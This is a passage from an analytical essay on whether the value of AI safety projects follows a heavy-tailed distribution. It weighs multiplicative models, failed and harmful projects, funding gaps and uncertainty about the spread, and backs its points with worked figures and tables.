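where value and result are both on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a forecaster's predictions have a correlation of 0.75 with test results, and those results explain a quarter of the variance in the projects' value. The correlation with value is then only about 0.38. If the true standard deviation between projects is one order of magnitude, picking the forecaster's favourite out of ten projects typically gives 3.8 times the value of a random pick, compared with 14 times if the test results had captured the projects' whole value. Nobody has measured that share for any AI safety agenda.

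## Which arguments for large true differences do not rely on the width of beliefs?

Some arguments that a few AI safety projects are worth far more than the rest do not depend on how unsure people are. In *Counterproductive Altruism*, Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) collected the usual arguments for the same claim about charity in general. Their heavy tail hypothesis is that the best causes, interventions or charities do orders of magnitude more good than the average ones, and account for a substantial part of all the good that altruistic work does.

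This is a strong claim because it compares the best projects with the average. If no project does harm, at most 1% of projects can be worth 100 times the average, and if 1% are, all the others must be worth nothing.

Effective altruists had already supported the hypothesis with extreme examples, data on many interventions, and the claim that charitable markets are inefficient. Kokotajlo and Oprea add some arguments, but two of them have familiar problems. The first is that estimating a charity's effectiveness means multiplying many independent variables, so the effectiveness of charities should be at least lognormally distributed. This has the same gap as Kaufman's argument from a single bednet spreadsheet. The second is that a donor's uncertainty about each intervention, before doing any research, covers many orders of magnitude. This is little evidence of real differences unless the unknowns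 are mostly independent.

Extreme examples are weak evidence because people find them in hindsight. *Steelmanning the Case Against Unquantifiable Interventions* points out that people try a vast number of programmes and search for the ones that work, so they will find some outliers even if the underlying distribution has a thin tail.

Data on charity cost-effectiveness may also overstate the true differences. *Charity cost-effectiveness really does follow a power law* fitted a power law to estimates for 93 health interventions. Under that curve, the best 1% would account for about 63% of the total value, but the paper's simulations indicated that the true values have a thinner tail than the estimates.

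AI safety is also a much narrower field than charity. In data that 80,000 Hours collected on US social programmes with positive benefits, the top 2.5% had about 16 times the average benefit-cost ratio. The figure was about 6 for education programmes alone and about 3 for criminal justice, though smaller samples also tend to contain fewer outliers.

### Work that needs several things to go right

A new safety technique reduces risk only if the idea is sound, the team can make it work, it is ready in time, and an AI company uses it. If projects differ in all these respects and the differences multiply together, some projects will be worth far more than others, regardless of what anyone believes about them.

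The economist Michael Kremer proposed a model like this for manufacturing in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *How much does performance differ between people?* (Daniel and Todd, 2021) describes one implication of the model, that the most able workers gather in the same few firms. Strengths would then tend to go together, which widens the spread.

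Some AI safety researchers make the same argument about their own field. A researcher needs time, drive, computing power, good collaborators and a sense of which problems matter, and excellent judgement is of little use without time. Few people have everything they need, so a few should account for most of the impact. Early success also attracts collaborators and money, which makes later success more likely.

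Ben West (2014), in *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude*, simulated charities with ten qualities, each equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10. When he added the qualities, most charities scored close to 50, and the middle 90% of such scores span a factor of less than two. When he multiplied them, the charities differed by many orders of magnitude, and the middle 90% of such products span a factor of about 29,000.

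Much of that range comes from letting each quality fall almost to zero. If each quality instead lies between 5 and 10, the middle 90% of the products span a factor of only about 8. Multiplication produces large differences only when the things being multiplied vary a lot.

How much projects differ in value also depends on whether those that are strong in one respect tend to be strong in others. In the table below, a project's value is the product of four lognormal factors, which could be its idea, team, timing and adoption.

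| One standard deviation of each factor | Relation between the factors | Typical ratio between two projects | Share of value in the best 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factor of 2 | Strengths go together (correlation of 0.5) | 8.0 | 44% |
| A factor of 2 | Independent | 3.7 | 17% |
| A factor of 2 | Strengths partly offset weaknesses (correlation of −0.2) | 2.3 | 7% |
| A factor of 1.26 | Independent | 1.6 | 3% |

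Nobody knows which row is closest to AI safety. Able people may choose better ideas and know more people at AI companies. But companies may be slower to adopt an unusual idea, and a well-timed topic may already have attracted many other researchers.

Cost is another factor. In the datasets that 80,000 Hours checked, cost and impact were only weakly related, so dividing impact by cost made the spread wider. Cost would cancel out if expensive projects did proportionally more good.

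Data on single programmes may also understate how much a funder's options differ in value, because a funder can combine several multipliers. A climate donor could fund advocacy instead of direct emissions cuts, and specifically advocacy for policies that speed up new technology. An AI safety donor could fund training for people who go on to advise governments. But every extra step can fail. If advocacy has a one in ten chance of moving ten times its cost in public money, and otherwise moves nothing, it does no more good on average than spending the money directly on the same things. Combining multipliers creates large differences in expected value only if the multipliers are still large after allowing for failure.

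Evidence from other kinds of work is mixed. Daniel and Todd cite a 2017 meta-analysis of job performance which favoured adding traits such as intelligence and personality over multiplying them, though mostly for ordinary jobs. They also compare how much of the total the top 1% account for in different fields:

| What the total measures | Share held by the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Output in jobs such as cooking | 3.7% |
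| Papers, among scientists with long careers | 4.0% |
| Citations, among the same scientists | 7.2% |
| Market value of companies funded by Y Combinator, a startup investor | Over 80% |

The citation figure comes from a multiplicative model. A scientist's total citations depend on how many papers they write, an ability factor that stays the same throughout their career, and luck, which varies from paper to paper. Each factor is lognormal, yet the best 1% of scientists get only about 7% of the citations. Safety research is more like science than cooking, so a moderate tail seems quite possible, although citations may vary less than the real value of the work.

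A project's effects on the world may not multiply even if its strengths do. Brian Tomasik made this point in the comments on West's post *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude*, which his scepticism about huge differences between charities had prompted. Suppose safety is the product of what researchers know and how much of it companies apply, and both now stand at 100. A project that raises each by 1 raises the product from 10,000 to 10,201. Each improvement alone would add 100, so their interaction adds only 1. Although one team can easily be twice as good as another, no ordinary project doubles what the whole field knows.

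Researchers could test the multiplicative account by having different people score the idea, team, timing and adoption of a few hundred finished AI safety projects. They would also need a separate measure of results, such as how much a technique reduced successful attacks on the systems that used it. If the account is right, better teams should improve results much more when the idea is good, and the scores should vary widely without offsetting one another.

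### Projects that achieve nothing or do harm

When most projects fail, a successful one can look infinitely better than a typical one. Daniel and Todd report that about three quarters of startup founders end up with nothing. The median payoff is therefore zero, so a successful founder's payoff can't be expressed as a multiple of it.

Suppose 70 of 100 equally expensive AI safety projects achieve nothing and the other 30 are each worth 10. The best are infinitely better than the median or the worst. But a funder who chose at random would get 3 on average, so always picking good projects would multiply the funder's impact by only about 3.3.

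Harmful projects can make the ratio between a good project's value and the average misleading. If 25 of the 70 failures are each worth −10, the mean falls to 0.5, and a good project is worth 20 times a random pick. But the gain from choosing a good project over a random one rises only from 7 to 9.5. If 30 projects are harmful, the mean is zero and the ratio is undefined. A funder who suspects that harm is common should look at the difference between projects' values as well as the ratio.

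Harmful policies are common in some fields. In the 80,000 Hours data, about 70 of roughly 370 US social policies (19%) made people worse off. The average ratio of benefits to costs was 22 for the helpful policies and −8 for the harmful ones. The overall average was about 16, so choosing at random would still have done a lot of good.

Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the harmful tail can be as heavy as the good one. One reason is crowding out, in which someone who takes on an important problem discourages a more competent person from doing so. If the more competent person would have succeeded, the harm is as large as that success would have been. A class of work can therefore do net harm even if almost every example is good. If 99 projects are each worth 1 and a hundredth is worth −200, the total is −101.

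The founding of the leading AI companies may be an example from AI safety. A commenter on a summary of *Counterproductive Altruism* suggested that the top two or three all grew out of concern about AI safety. Another replied that the same people might otherwise have worked at Google or Meta, with much less of a safety culture. If founding these companies did great good or great harm, the effect could outweigh that of hundreds of ordinary grants. People who know the field well disagree about which it was.

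An audit of past grants would help if it recorded failures and harms as carefully as successes, and estimated how many projects achieved nothing and how many sped up dangerous AI development. A high failure rate would confirm that the best projects are far above the median. The audit would confirm that they are also far above the mean only if it showed that a few projects produced most of the benefit.

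### Good projects that stay short of money

When traders notice that a company's shares are too cheap, they buy them and the price rises. Donors don't compete for charities this way, so an excellent project might go without money for years. Many donors may not be looking for one. According to the bibliography in *Distribution of cost-effectiveness*, Caviola and colleagues (2020) found that laypeople expect charities to differ only modestly in cost-effectiveness, while experts expect much larger differences.

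Tomasik (2014), in *Why charities usually don't differ astronomically in expected cost-effectiveness*, argues that the gaps between charities are smaller than they look. He accepts that some academics matter hundreds of times more to their field than others, but points out that outstanding academics also get grants more easily. The relevant measure for a donor is how much good an extra dollar would do. If this is inversely proportional to the money a project already has, a project that is 100 times as good as another at equal funding is only 10 times as good a use of the next dollar once it has ten times the other's funding.

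AI safety was one of Tomasik's examples. In 2014 he guessed that research on controlling AGI received about $1 million a year, which made an extra dollar look extraordinarily valuable. But he expected the subject to become a recognised part of computer science, making early work a tiny share of the total. By late 2017 he thought this had largely happened. But he also recognised that early work may have made the subject respectable, in which case it was very valuable.

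*Steelmanning the Case Against Unquantifiable Interventions* likewise argues that very effective interventions quickly attract enough money, though it sets existential risk aside. One reader offered AI alignment research around 2010 as a counterexample. The author replied that this research did have funding. But a field can have some funding and still have far too little.

Tomasik thinks side effects narrow the gaps between charities further. In his example, charity A does 1,000 units of good through its main activity and charity B does 1. Charity A's side effects are worth 10, 40 and −20, and charity B's are worth 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The totals are 1,030 and 7, so the ratio falls from 1,000 to about 147.

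People also move between projects. If 5% of those who join a weak project later move to a strong one, recruiting for the weak project is worth about 5% as much as recruiting for the strong one, or less if people also move from the strong project to the weak one. On this view, a mediocre training programme for AI safety is unlikely to be a thousand times worse than an excellent one, because some of its graduates will end up doing excellent work.

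Tomasik suspects that many charities differ by at most a factor of 10 to 100, and that charities in the same field probably differ by less than a factor of five. These are guesses, and he calls his arguments weak. Side effects narrow the ratio in his example only because charity B's side effects are six times as large as its main effect. West replied that side effects may grow in proportion to the main effect, which would leave the ratio unchanged. For example, handing out twice as many bednets should also lead to twice as much extra schooling.

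Tomasik's ratios also ignore whether a charity does good or harm. A project worth 1 and a project worth −1 have impacts of the same size, but the difference between them matters greatly to a funder.

Eight years later, Tomasik still thought he was basically right, but he said differences would be somewhat larger if a small group of people had far more influence over the future than everyone else and donors could identify them before they were very well known. The leading AI companies may have that much influence, but they are already famous, so plenty of other people are trying to influence them too.

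A funder could test how well money reaches good AI safety projects by tracking the applicants it rejects, ideally after choosing at random which borderline applicants to fund. If the strongest rejected applicants usually find money elsewhere, good projects are getting funded reasonably well. If they give up, and nobody else does the work over the next few years, large differences in the value of an extra dollar can persist.

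### Being unsure how large the differences are

A funder who doesn't know how much projects differ in value should expect more outliers than a middle estimate of the spread would suggest. Suppose values are lognormally distributed, and the standard deviation of their base-10 logarithms is equally likely to be 0.3 or 1.0. The share of projects worth more than 30 times the median is about 7% if the standard deviation is 1.0, and less than one in a million if it is 0.3. The funder should therefore expect about 3.5% of projects to be worth that much, whereas assuming a standard deviation of 0.65, halfway between the two, would give 1.2%.

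The result depends on how likely the funder thinks the wide spread is:

| Probability that the standard deviation is 1.0 | Expected share of projects above 30 times the median | A project in the top 1% is worth at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Almost none | 5 times the median |
| 10% | 0.7% | 19 times |
| 50% | 3.5% | 110 times |
| 100% | 7.0% | 210 times |

Daniel and Todd draw practical advice from this kind of mixture. If some people will predictably have far more impact than others, it makes sense to look for those people instead of recruiting widely. A recruiter or funder who is unsure whether the tail is heavy should move towards acting as if it is, "but not all the way", and should move less the less likely a heavy tail seems. Daniel and Todd also recommend asking what share of the total the top 1% or 0.1% would hold, instead of whether a distribution counts as heavy-tailed.

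The advice makes sense because careful evaluation takes about as much work whether the spread is narrow or wide. If the two spreads are equally likely, and projects have the same average value either way, learning the exact values of ten projects and backing the best would do about five times as much good as picking one at random. That is halfway between the earlier figures of 2.5 and 7.6.

None of this is evidence that the spread is large. In this example, either about 7% of AI safety projects are worth more than 30 times the median or almost none are, and calculations about the funder's uncertainty can't show which. The 3.5% figure depends on the funder's initial 50% probability that the spread is large. A more sceptical funder who started with 10% would get 0.7%.

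It also doesn't show that anyone can identify the best projects, which *Unravelling the Mystery of Distributions of Impact* treats as a separate question. Daniel and Todd use a simple model to illustrate the problem, in which performance is intelligence multiplied by luck. If luck has a heavy tail and intelligence doesn't, results will be heavy-tailed, but predictions based on intelligence won't be.

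In the citation model, the top 1% of scientists by ability can expect about three times as many citations per paper as the average scientist, but the luckiest 1% of papers get nearly nine times as many as papers with average luck. If timing affects AI safety projects the way luck affects papers in this model, funders may see very large differences in results between projects that looked much more alike when they were choosing.

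Daniel and Todd still guess that predictable performance is often heavy-tailed in complex work. They say they base this guess more on general impressions than on the evidence they reviewed, and that their research made them slightly less confident in it.

Results from even a small number of AI safety projects could reduce the uncertainty. If the standard deviation is 1.0, a batch of 50 projects has about a 97% chance of including at least one worth more than 30 times the median. Finding none would lower a funder's probability of the wide spread from 50% to about 3%. Finding one or two would be harder to interpret, because luck and measurement error also produce outliers. Outliers would be much stronger evidence of a wide spread if the funder had rated the projects beforehand, the outliers were among the favourites, and the same thing happened with the next 50.
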